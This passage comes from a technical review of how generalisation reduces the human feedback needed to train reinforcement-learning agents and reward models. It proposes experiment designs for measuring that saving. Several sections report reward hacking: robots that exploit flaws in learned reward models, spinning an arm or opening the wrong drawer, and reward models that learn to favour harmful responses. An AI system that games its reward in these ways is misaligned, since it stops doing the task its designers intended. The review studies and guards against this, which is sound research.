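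Loosely matched advice helps only when it is better than what the agent would do otherwise. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so a roughly suitable action is an improvement. For example, if loosely matched advice would earn 60% of the adviser's reward, it would help an agent that earns 10% by itself but hold back one that could earn 80%. Averaging adds to the problem, because the mean of five roughly suitable actions may not be quite right for any state. In Inverted Pendulum, the encoder agents' rewards fell later in training, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging unsuitable advice.

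The threshold needs careful tuning because a small change can greatly alter how often the agent reuses advice. Liang and Cruz used 0.95 for Cart-Pole, 0.97 for Ant and 0.995 for Inverted Pendulum, which correspond to angles of about 18, 14 and 6 degrees between two lists.

One remedy is to begin with a wide similarity and narrow it during training. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, Q-learning that uses a table with similarities still finds the best policy, under the usual assumptions, if the similarity between different entries shrinks to zero at least as fast as the step size. For stored advice, Liang and Cruz suggest combining fewer memories as training goes on, or making old advice fade faster.

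Their results are weaker evidence about human feedback than the large counts might suggest. The advisers were simulated, gave advice on half of all steps, and never made a mistake in the main experiments. With an adviser who was right 90% of the time, the encoder agent performed worse, as other interactive agents did, because finding similar advice doesn't show whether that advice was correct.

A bigger problem is how the encoder learned what is similar. Before the experiment, Liang and Cruz trained it to predict the actions of a teacher network that had already learned the task, so two situations counted as similar if the teacher would act alike in both. That is close to the ideal measure of similarity for reusing advice, but it requires many of the teacher's actions, which the comparison doesn't count as feedback. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that this extra supervision may account for part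 of the improvement. If a human trainer had to supply those actions, the preparation could take more of their effort than reusing the advice later saves.

An encoder can also learn without human feedback, as Deep TAMER's did by compressing and reconstructing game images. But this training doesn't prioritise the details that matter to the trainer.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

People can also teach the encoder directly. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three movements of a robot arm and asked which two were most similar. Two movements that look quite different might both keep a coffee mug close to the table and away from a laptop, and someone who cares about those distances would call them similar.

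If a person picks A and B as the similar pair and C as the odd one out, training reduces

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two encodings and m is a margin. The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least m. If d(A, B) is 3, both other distances are 2 and m is 1, the loss is 4, and training pulls A and B together while pushing C away. The system then fits a reward model to ordinary comparisons, using the encoder's output as features.

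These questions don't depend on a particular goal. One person may want the mug near the laptop and another far from it, but both can recognise that the distance matters. The same encoder can therefore serve people with different preferences.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated people. When trained on 1,000 similarity answers, their encoder led to better predictions of new preferences than the alternatives, both on a small grid and for a robot arm whose movements took 2,037 numbers to describe. With only 100 answers, its predictions for the arm were no better than guessing. An encoder trained to reconstruct the arm's movements did very badly. Encoders trained on preference comparisons often did worse than a network with random weights, perhaps because they picked up features that happened to correlate with the preferred movements.

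In a test, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The resulting encoder was about twice as good as a random one at recovering the two features that mattered. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, though by much less than in the simulations. It worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers Bobu and colleagues had left out of training, which supports sharing one encoder among many users. Some participants struggled to judge which movements were similar when the two features pointed in different directions.

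None of this measures how much feedback is saved. In the test with people, both systems used the same number of preference answers, but the better one also used 1,000 similarity answers. The encoder reduces the total number of answers only if enough people share it. If it saved each person 50 comparisons, 20 people would have to use it to offset the 1,000 similarity answers.

The system in *What Matters to You?* (2023) uses preference comparisons for this purpose. It starts with an encoder already trained on images and uses all the human comparisons to adjust it. It then calculates the reward by matching features, without fitting a separate reward model. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) reports that this method needed half as much human data in simulation as standard learning from preferences. In three object-handling tasks with real robots, it needed a fifth as much preference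 data as earlier methods. Starting from a trained encoder may be why comparisons worked here when they had failed in Bobu's simulations. But the encoder may not account for all of the saving, because the method also calculates its reward differently.

### Asking people which parts of an image matter

A trainer who judges an action usually knows what they based the judgement on. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes EXPAND, a system that lets trainers convey this. The trainer labels an action as good or bad and marks the relevant parts of the image, such as the ball and the paddles in the video game Pong.

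The system makes several copies of the image and blurs everything outside the marked areas by different amounts. It then trains the agent to apply the same label to every copy and to predict nearly the same values for the copies as for the original. One judgement thus covers many images that differ only in details the trainer considers irrelevant. Here the trainer defines similarity by pointing out which differences the agent should ignore, without having to say how close two states are.

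With simulated trainers, EXPAND learned a nearly optimal policy with 35% fewer steps and feedback signals in Pong and in a small taxi game. In Enduro, a driving game, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER, an earlier method, took 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent given only good-or-bad feedback. Because the agents received feedback at fixed intervals, Guan and colleagues inferred the reduction in feedback from the reduction in steps.

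They also tried blurring or cropping images without regard to what the trainer had marked. This didn't help, and in some games it made learning worse, so the benefit seems to come from knowing what is irrelevant and not just from having more images. The method depends on complete markings, because the system teaches the agent to ignore any important object the trainer forgets to mark.

Marking images takes time, but Guan and colleagues reduced the work with software that detects and tracks objects, so trainers mostly had to deselect the irrelevant ones. In a small Enduro test, human trainers gave 2,026 judgements in 30 minutes with markings and 2,405 without, so each marked judgement took about 19% longer. The agent that received markings performed clearly better. If markings also reduced the number of judgements needed from people by a third, as they did in the simulated Enduro test, trainers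 would spend about 21% less time in total.

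## Testing whether generalisation is what saved the feedback

To test whether generalisation saves feedback, an experimenter has to train two agents that differ only in how far one judgement spreads. One keeps a table, the other fits a function, and both get the same human feedback. If N(p) is the number of signals an agent needs to reach a performance level p, the saving is

N(p) with the table / N(p) with the function

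A value of 3 means that the agent with the function needed a third as many signals.

None of the best-known experiments made this comparison. Liang and Cruz came closest by comparing exact matching with learned encoders, but they measured how often agents reused advice, not how much advice the agents needed.

### Human signals against the game's own reward

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published programs that learned from the game's score. One cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. An unstable version of it cleared about 42 lines in its third game but had lost the skill by its fifth. Others learned nothing for 100 to 500 games, though the best eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game.

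These figures are numbers of games, so they measure sample efficiency. They also leave out two practice runs by each trainer. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), an earlier account of the experiment, plots the total strength of the feedback in each game. The total rose until the third game and then fell sharply, but we can't work out from this how many signals the agents needed to reach a given score.

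A table with a separate entry for each board would probably have failed. A board of 10 by 20 squares has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁶⁰, so the agent would rarely see the same board twice once a game was under way. TAMER instead used 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. But some of the slower programs used the same kind of function approximator, so the approximator alone can't explain TAMER's speed.

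The comparison in Mountain Car was better controlled. The rival algorithm, Sarsa(λ), learned long-term values from the task's usual reward, using the same Gaussian features and linear model as TAMER. Knox and Stone tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over 3 episodes and another over 20. On average, TAMER agents trained by nineteen people beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally. Because TAMER and Sarsa(λ) used the same features, the gain came from the human signal rather than from approximation. Each trainer completed three runs, so replacing the linear model with a table in one of them would have provided the missing comparison between learning with and without approximation.

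### A deep network against a linear model

Warnell and colleagues compared two function approximators. Nine people each trained Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling for 15 minutes, after 10 minutes of practice, and typically gave about 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own mean score after 7 minutes, or about 470 signals if the trainers gave feedback at a steady rate. Another five people trained the original linear TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

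That failure counts against the simplest form of the claim, because the linear model spread judgements between states too.

The success of Deep TAMER is harder to attribute, because it differed from linear TAMER in four ways:

- An encoder compressed the 51,200 pixel values of two game screens into 100 numbers. It had learned to do this beforehand, from screens that a randomly acting agent produced.
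- A small network with two hidden layers replaced the linear model.
- The loss compared each signal with a separate prediction for every recent step, whereas TAMER makes one prediction for the averaged steps.
- The agent stored all feedback and kept training on it. In 100 steps, it typically made four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones.

The encoder may well have mattered most. With the encoder fixed, the deep system had to learn only the small network's weights from the trainers' feedback. There were about 2,000 of these, while a linear model of the raw pixels has at least 51,200 weights to learn.

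Warnell and colleagues did not test a linear model that takes the encoder's 100 numbers as input and learns from the same stored feedback, which would have shown how much the network added. They also did not test a table with one entry for each group of similar encoder outputs, which would have shown whether applying judgements about one group to others reduced the feedback needed. Their experiment therefore shows that features matter, but not that a table would need more feedback.

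### Human comparisons against the true reward

Christiano and colleagues needed little human input relative to their agents' experience. In Atari games, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips while the agent trained for 50 million steps, or about one comparison for every 9,100 steps. Each pair contained two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the total. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. A typical comparison took 3 to 5 seconds.

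The experiment compared human answers, answers calculated from the true reward, and the true reward itself, so it measured how well a learned reward can replace the true one. In the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as calculated answers to equally efficient. All the reward models were deep networks, so the experiment did not compare them with a tabular reward model.

People saw only a small share of the steps, which is still good indirect evidence for generalisation. In the Atari games, the reward model received four images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time and had to provide a reward for every step that nobody watched. A table that stored rewards for exact images would have had no entry for nearly all of those steps.

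A deep network may not have been necessary for the robots, though. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards were quadratic functions of the input variables, so a simpler approach could have learned them. With 20 variables, a quadratic function has 231 weights, including the constant, so 700 comparisons is not a surprisingly small number.

### Recent label counts

The best recent evidence that spreading judgements saves feedback comes from robotics. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, copied a few preferences to thousands of unlabelled pairs of clips. A network pretrained on videos of everyday human activities encoded the clips, and the system matched labelled clips with unlabelled ones to minimise the total distance between them. If one unlabelled clip matched a preferred clip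 and another matched a rejected one, the system labelled the first as preferred to the second.

For comparison, they trained a reward model on the original answers only. Both versions used the same method to learn a policy.

| Task | Answers | Original answers only | With copied preferences | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and hopping (average score) | 10 | 65.3 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
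| Simulated object handling (success rate) | 10 | 31.0% | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| Real robot lifting a banana | 5 | 50% | 80% | – |
| Real robot opening a drawer | 10 | 50% | 70% | – |

Without copying, the reward model needed 50 to 100 answers to match the true reward in walking and hopping, and about 1,000 in object handling. With copying, ten answers came close to matching it in both kinds of task, which suggests that copying reduces the number of answers needed at least fivefold. The results with the real robot are much less certain, because each percentage comes from only ten attempts.

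Copying preferences doesn't always help. Luu and colleagues also tested an older method that copies them according to the reward model's own predictions. It raised average success in object handling from 31.0% to 51.0%, but lowered the average score in walking and hopping from 65.3 to 59.5. A good measure of similarity seems to be essential. Both versions in the results table use function approximation, so the experiment compares narrower with wider generalisation and doesn't show how a lookup table would perform.

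Asghari and colleagues found a tenfold saving in language models, but wider generalisation probably explains little of it, because all their methods started from the same 9-billion-parameter model and used reward models of about the same size. The standard method collected all its answers before training, whereas the best one learned after every 64 answers and asked about the two responses on which an ensemble of small networks disagreed most. A larger language model, itself trained on human feedback, supplied the answers. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million answers, but that is an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

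*ResponseRank* (2025) reports a smaller saving on human data. A reward model that also learned from how strongly people agreed about each pair of responses needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the standard model's final benchmark score. However, measuring agreement takes several people's answers per pair, while the standard model can learn from one, so the reduction in human work could be smaller than 30%, or zero. When the model used how strong people said their preferences were, the improvement was not statistically significant.

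### Other causes of a saving

A model can learn much of what it needs from pre-training, before anyone gives feedback. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains reward models on top of a frozen pre-trained network with no human labels. When a system needs only ten human answers, that may be mostly because of what its encoder learned during pre-training.

A similar problem arises when the designer provides a rough reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used preferences only to learn a correction to such a reward. Their robots learned faster than PEBBLE's with the same schedule of questions. But in some versions the rough reward came from a designer's formula or from 50 demonstrations, both of which are also human input.

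Replaying stored feedback lets an agent learn more from each signal without generalising it to more states. With a step size of 0.1, ten passes over the same signal move a table entry 65% of the way towards the person's judgement, compared with 10% for a single pass. If only the agent with function approximation replays its feedback, the comparison makes the table look worse than it is.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of function. *SENIOR* (2025) reports better feedback efficiency, but its system both picks clips with clearly different movements and uses preferences to guide exploration, so neither change accounts for the whole result. The timing of questions also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. In some tasks, their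 agents also performed worse when questions were chosen because several reward models' predictions differed than when questions were chosen at random.

Scores also depend on how the agent learns from the predicted reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compares its own agent, which learned values, with Christiano and colleagues' policy-gradient agent. With 6,800 labels, the value learner scored 3,000 in Beamrider and 1,600 in Enduro. With 5,500 labels, the policy-gradient agent scored 10,000 in Beamrider and 0 in Enduro. The value learner scored higher in Beamrider, 4,000, with half as many labels, which suggests that small differences between such scores mean little.

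According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on learning robot behaviour from preferences uses simulated trainers, whose answers are calculated from a known reward, because human answers cost too much. Calculated answers are consistent and often depend on the same variables that the reward model receives, which makes them unusually easy to generalise. In the 2018 Atari experiments, human trainers made errors 5% to 10% of the time, enough to do serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge but not in most games. But simulated answers aren't always better. Luu and colleagues used human labels for one hopping task because calculated labels didn't work for any of the earlier methods, even in large numbers.

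Finally, the size of a saving depends on the target level of performance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a language model's improvement in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that training may change the model enough. Suppose a new method always gives 10% more improvement than an old one from the same number of comparisons. By this rule, the old method would need about 4,300 comparisons to match the new one at 1,000, a fourfold saving, and about 1.1 million to match it at 100,000, an elevenfold saving.

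### A test that separates the causes

The test needs a task that a tabular agent can learn in a reasonable time, such as Mountain Car with position and velocity each divided into 20 intervals. Comparing five agents on this task separates the effects of generalisation from those of an encoder.

| Agent | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Table with one entry per cell and action | Provides the baseline |
| Overlapping tiles that can distinguish the same cells | Measures the effect of spreading judgements to neighbouring cells |
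| The same tiles after randomly shuffling the cells | Checks whether similarity matters, since each judgement now spreads to unrelated cells |
| Table with one entry per group of encoder outputs and action | Measures the effect of the encoder |
| Network that receives the encoder outputs | Measures the effect of a function approximator when both agents have the encoder |

Everything else should be the same, including how the agents explore, replay feedback, allow for the trainer's reaction time and choose questions. Each agent should also get the same amount of tuning. For the table, this includes trying wider cells, because a badly chosen table would exaggerate the saving. Experimenters can tune the agents with a simulated trainer that makes mistakes and sometimes stays silent, and use people only for the final test.

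The final test should have two parts:

1. Record one set of human judgements and give it to every agent in the same order. Check how well each agent predicts judgements that it hasn't seen. This makes the human input identical, but the agents don't influence which states people judge.
2. Have each trainer teach every agent live, in random order and without knowing which is which. The feedback can now differ between agents, as it would in real use, but each trainer serves as their own comparison.

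In the live part, the experimenter pauses learning after every 10 signals and runs 20 test episodes. An agent reaches a target when its average over the 20 episodes meets that target in three tests in a row, which makes a lucky result less likely to qualify. The experimenter then counts the signals the agent received before the first of those three tests. The experimenter should fix at least two targets beforehand, one easy and one close to the best known performance, and set a limit on the number of signals. A run that hits the limit without reaching the target stays in the results as "over 1,000", for example, because dropping failed runs would make the worse agent look better than it is.

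The report should give the number of signals, the trainer's time and the number of environment steps separately. It should also list any human input given before the test, such as practice, demonstrations and labels for the encoder.

### Calculating the saving

Suppose eight trainers teach the agents with the table and the tiles, with these invented results:

| Trainer | Signals with table | Signals with tiles | Ratio |
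|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 200 | 3.0 |
| B | 500 | 200 | 2.5 |
| C | 900 | 250 | 3.6 |
| D | 700 | 350 | 2.0 |
| E | 480 | 150 | 3.2 |
| F | over 1,000 | 250 | over 4.0 |
| G | 660 | 300 | 2.2 |
| H | 840 | 240 | 3.5 |

The median ratio is 3.1, so a typical trainer gave about 68% fewer signals with the tiles. The median doesn't depend on how many signals trainer F would eventually have needed with the table. A 93% confidence interval for the median runs from 2.2 to 3.6, the second-smallest and second-largest of the eight ratios. All eight trainers needed fewer signals with the tiles. If neither agent had an advantage, all eight trainers would favour the same agent only about 0.8% of the time.

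Counting human input from before the test can change the result considerably. If the better agent had needed 300 human labels to prepare its features, trainer A's total would rise from 200 to 500 and the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.2. If all eight trainers used those same features, each trainer's share of the 300 labels would be 37.5, and trainer A's ratio would be about 2.5.

A system that also chooses its questions needs two more agents, so that both the table and the function run with random and with chosen questions. Suppose the median numbers of signals are:

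| | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 600 | 480 |
| Function | 200 | 80 |

A study that compared only the table using random questions against the function using chosen ones would report a 7.5-fold reduction in feedback. Replacing the table with the function cuts the feedback needed by a factor of 3 when questions are random and 6 when they are chosen. Choosing questions cuts it by a factor of 1.25 with the table and 2.5 with the function. Because each improvement makes the other more useful, the 7.5 can't be split into a fixed share for each, so a study should report all four results.

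## When similar-looking states need different judgements

Suppose cell 60 of the corridor is dangerous. Nobody has judged it, but the "+1" at cell 50 has raised its prediction to 0.5, so the agent walks in. The trainer says "−1". The error is −1.5, and a full correction lowers the prediction for cell 60 to −1. Cell 50 shares two of its four tiles with cell 60, so its prediction falls by half as much, from 1 to 0.25.

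### Repeating the same corrections

If the trainer praises cell 50 again, its prediction returns to 1, but the prediction for cell 60 rises to −0.625. Another "−1" at cell 60 then lowers the prediction for cell 50 to 0.81. As the trainer alternates between the two cells, each further judgement halves the remaining error. It takes six judgements in all to bring both predictions within 0.05 of the right value, whereas a table would need two.

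This is *interference*, and it gets worse the more features the two states share. If a fraction κ of each correction reaches the other state, each further judgement multiplies the error by κ. Four judgements are enough when the danger is at cell 65, where κ is 0.25, but it takes 14 when the danger is at cell 55, where κ is 0.75. In the second case, the first "−1" also lowers cell 50 to −0.31, so the agent starts avoiding a cell that the trainer has just praised. A trainer would notice that good behaviour disappears after they criticise something else, and that they have to keep repeating the same corrections.

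The trainer doesn't have to repeat the judgements, though, because an agent that stores both can alternate between them until the errors vanish. It then predicts 1 for cells 40 to 54, 0 for cells 55 to 59 and −1 for cells 60 to 74, from two human inputs. Replaying feedback therefore replaces much of the extra human feedback that interference would require with computing time.

Narrower features also help, but the agent then needs more judgements. With two tilings of tiles ten cells wide, cells 50 and 60 share no tiles, and the agent can still make distinctions as fine as before. But each judgement changes the estimates for 15 cells instead of 35. In a corridor that is safe throughout, the agent would need seven judgements instead of three to get the sign of every estimate right.

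If the designer knows what makes cell 60 different, a better remedy is to add a feature for it. Suppose this feature equals 2 in dangerous cells and 0 elsewhere, and the step size is 1/8, so that one judgement still corrects the whole error at cell 60. The "−1" then lowers the estimate for cell 50 only to 0.625. It also lowers the estimate for every other dangerous cell in the corridor by at least 0.75, however far away.

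### States that look identical to the agent

Cells 50 to 54 share all four tiles, so the agent could not learn that cell 54 is dangerous and cell 50 is safe. A "+1" at cell 50 and a "−1" at cell 54 overwrite each other, and replaying them doesn't help. With small steps, the prediction for both cells settles near the average of the judgements. If the trainer praises cell 50 three times for every time they criticise cell 54, both predictions end up near 0.5, and the agent keeps walking into danger. This problem is called *aliasing*, and it occurs when the features leave out something on which the judgement depends.

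*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example using a simulated robot that feeds a patient. When the reward model received information about the food, the trained robot succeeded in 97% of attempts. Without that information, the reward model could not distinguish a full spoon from an empty one. The robot trained with this model brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without observing the food, so the reward model needed the missing information, but the robot did not.

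Sometimes a reward model's input contains the information it needs, but in a form that is too hard to extract. In another of their tasks, a robot had to scratch an itch, which meant touching the right spot, moving between touches and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all the numbers needed to check this, but the robot still didn't learn to scratch when given more data, a larger network or perfectly consistent answers. Adding one feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched properly greatly improved performance.

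Differences between people can cause similar trouble, because one user may want a short answer where another wants a detailed one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models for language models on prompts written to convey different preferences. Even the best model picked the right response from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. The prompts contained the users' preferences, so the reward models were failing to use information they were given.

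Aliasing usually shows up as an error that stays high however many judgements the agent receives. An inconsistent trainer causes the same symptom, so the designer can show the trainer some scenes twice to tell the two apart. If the trainer gives each repeated scene the same answer both times but judges scenes with nearly identical features differently, the features are the problem. The designer can then add the missing feature, or a short history of recent states if the difference lies in what has just happened. In a system that reuses stored advice, like Liang and Cruz's, a tighter similarity threshold helps only if the encoder gives the states different outputs.

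### Forgetting in networks

Tiles keep a judgement from affecting distant states, but most neural networks don't, because nearly every weight influences the predictions for nearly every state. Trainers mostly judge what the agent is doing at the moment, so several hundred judgements may come from one part of the task. Each shifts predictions elsewhere a little, and the trainer doesn't notice the resulting errors because the agent never visits the states where they would show.

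The damage becomes visible when the agent returns to a situation it had mastered and gets it wrong. Similarly, the TurtleBot trained with TAMER tended to forget what it had learned earlier. Designers can catch the problem sooner by setting aside some early judgements and checking after each batch of training that the network still predicts them.

Replay is again the main remedy. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict a person's feedback in Atari games and updated it on all the stored feedback after every 300 new signals. Replay preserves what the network learned earlier only if the store still contains relevant examples, so a store of limited size should keep examples from every part of the task instead of just the latest ones.

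### States alike in meaning but far apart in features

Too little generalisation is easier to overlook, because it doesn't make any existing prediction worse. The agent fails to apply earlier feedback to a similar state, so the person has to repeat it. If praise for handling a glass carefully doesn't affect how a robot handles a china cup, function approximation hasn't reduced the feedback needed for those two objects.

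Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen with language reward models. In a simplified setting with one-word responses and a fixed internal representation, they trained both versions to fit the same comparisons perfectly. The version that takes its reward from the probability of the response stays at 50% accuracy on words absent from the training data, however long training lasts. The version with the linear layer can rank such words correctly if the representation already places words with similar meanings close together.

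Even good reward models are sensitive to wording and format. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed questions from a standard test in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. In the mathematics questions, every correct response had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one leading reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The original score was therefore high partly because the model had generalised from feedback using the format, which happened to accompany correct answers.

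Other changes do less harm. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which accuracy was 72.3% on familiar kinds of prompts and responses. It fell to 70.29% when the researchers translated the prompts, and to 65.69% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones.

To fix this, Wu and colleagues train the reward model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. A language model can write the paraphrases, so this takes no additional human judgements. On a set of difficult chat questions, a standard reward model's accuracy was 16.6 percentage points lower on the altered inputs than on the originals. The new training reduced this gap to 8.7 points, partly because accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered questions rose modestly, from 54.1% to 57.7%.

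Judgements can also spread further than intended. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons to favour harmful responses, and then favoured them on open-ended general questions too. A harmless preference taught in the same way did not carry over to such questions. So one can't measure how far one kind of judgement generalises and assume that others generalise equally far.

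### Predictions far from any judged state

With tiles, predictions far from any judged cell stay at 0, which is uninformative but moderate. A linear model whose only feature is position can make extreme predictions there. If a trainer scores cell 40 at 0 and cell 50 at 1, the model fits both scores exactly with a straight line and predicts 5.9 for cell 99. This is the highest prediction in the corridor, even though the agent has the least evidence about that cell.

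ReLU networks behave similarly, because their output also continues in a straight line far enough from their training data. Xiao and colleagues warn that a network gives an output for any input, and that this output is arbitrary for a state unlike anything in its training. The output is a single number, which doesn't show whether the network was trained on many judgements of similar states or none.

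Testing on held-out judgements doesn't reveal the problem if those judgements come from the same states as the training data. The designer has to look at the states the trained agent reaches, check how far they are from the judged ones, and have a person judge a sample of them.

### How training seeks out the errors

A reward model that is accurate on average can still be a bad thing to maximise. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 behaviours that are all truly worth 0, and the reward model's errors are random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward will typically have a prediction of about 3.2, so an agent that chooses it has selected the largest overestimate. More training lets the agent search more behaviours, so it can find larger errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows in a wide range of environments that optimising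 an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowers true performance, and derives a rule for stopping before that point.

Tien and colleagues tested this on three robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from the true reward, so the reward models had plenty of data. They then trained agents on the learned reward and on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
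|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning succeeded in finding behavior that the reward model scored highly. In all three tasks, the failing agent received a higher learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Faster joint movement had coincided with slightly higher reward in the training clips, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the spinning arm moved far faster than any arm in the clips. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. Signed distance becomes negative behind the mouth,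 so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

Removing features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the reward model needed the misleading feature. Using a larger network didn't reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network predicted the true reward more accurately than a smaller one on the training clips, but less accurately in the states that the agent reached.

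A designer who watches the result can easily spot a spinning arm. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied errors that are much harder to see because the agent improves at the same time. They told a robot arm to open the middle drawer and trained it on scores from Robometer, a general reward model that compares camera images with an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained it on a signal from the simulator that showed whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

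An overall accuracy test would not have revealed this. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. Against failures where the agent opened the wrong drawer, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, so the reward model barely distinguished between the two drawers.

A formula explains why both outcomes became more common. If training penalises changes from the initial policy, each attempt's probability under the best policy is its initial probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more frequent whenever its average score is above the average over all attempts.

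At the start, 17% of attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 69% scored about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, the formula would give 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers. The real training runs ended with 27% successes and 25% wrong drawers. Wrong-drawer attempts became more common even though they scored slightly lower than successes, because both scored well above the many attempts that achieved little.

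The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. In a second simulated task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted in advance which of three arrangements would lead to more stacks of the wrong cube. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

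To use their prediction method before training, the designer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt, and checks whether any type of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The predictions were right in all nine of their studies, though they made two of them after training.

They also found a fix. After each attempt, the simulator put every object the instruction hadn't named back in its original place, and Robometer scored the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. In the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The fix needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator and an instruction that names the right object.

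A reward model that works for one agent can fail for another. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used learned rewards to train new agents from scratch and found failures in both tabular and continuous control tasks. This is probably because feedback collected during training corrects the reward model mainly in the states the first agent visits, and a new agent may visit others. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward model should therefore test it by training a new agent from scratch.

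### Discarding uncertain predictions

If an agent could tell which predictions had little evidence behind them, it could ignore them. Xiao and colleagues built such a filter into FRESH. A person labels actions and states in recorded play as good or bad, and a network learns to predict these labels. The network has ten output branches for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different random sample of the feedback. When the network predicts that an action or state is good, the agent adds a small bonus to the game's own reward, unless the branches disagree too much.

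In Bowling, the agents scored 187 on average, 21.4% more than a human expert, while the best of the compared agents that learned without human feedback scored 70.5. In Skiing, they matched the expert's score of −4,400. With only one branch, the agents had no measure of disagreement and scored below the expert in Bowling. They did better with ten branches than with five or twenty.

The best filter kept about 97% of the predictions for actions and 85% of those for states. Keeping 97% of the state predictions made performance worse. Discarding 15% of the action predictions also made it worse, because a strict filter removes useful generalisation along with the errors.

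FRESH measures disagreement between branches by numbering the actions and calculating the standard deviation of the numbers that the branches choose. An even split between actions 1 and 2 gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the prediction passes the best filter, while an even split between actions 1 and 4 gives about 1.6, so the prediction fails. Counting how many branches agree would be a better measure, because the numbering is arbitrary.

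Disagreement between the branches also can't reveal a mistake they all share. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon in front of the mouth, so branches trained on different samples of them would probably all have learned the same wrong rule.

A *Gaussian process* calculates uncertainty directly from distance. It treats judgements as noisy measurements of an unknown function, and assumes that the function's values in two states are correlated according to a kernel k. If k equals 1 between a state and itself and the noise in a judgement has variance v, then after one judgement h in state s₁, the prediction for state s and its variance are

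prediction = h × k(s₁, s) / (1 + v)

variance = 1 − k(s₁, s)² / (1 + v)

As s moves away from s₁, the kernel falls towards 0, the prediction returns to 0 and the variance rises to 1. The table shows this for the "+1" at cell 50, using the same Gaussian kernel as before and a noise variance of 0.1.

| Cell | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 70 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

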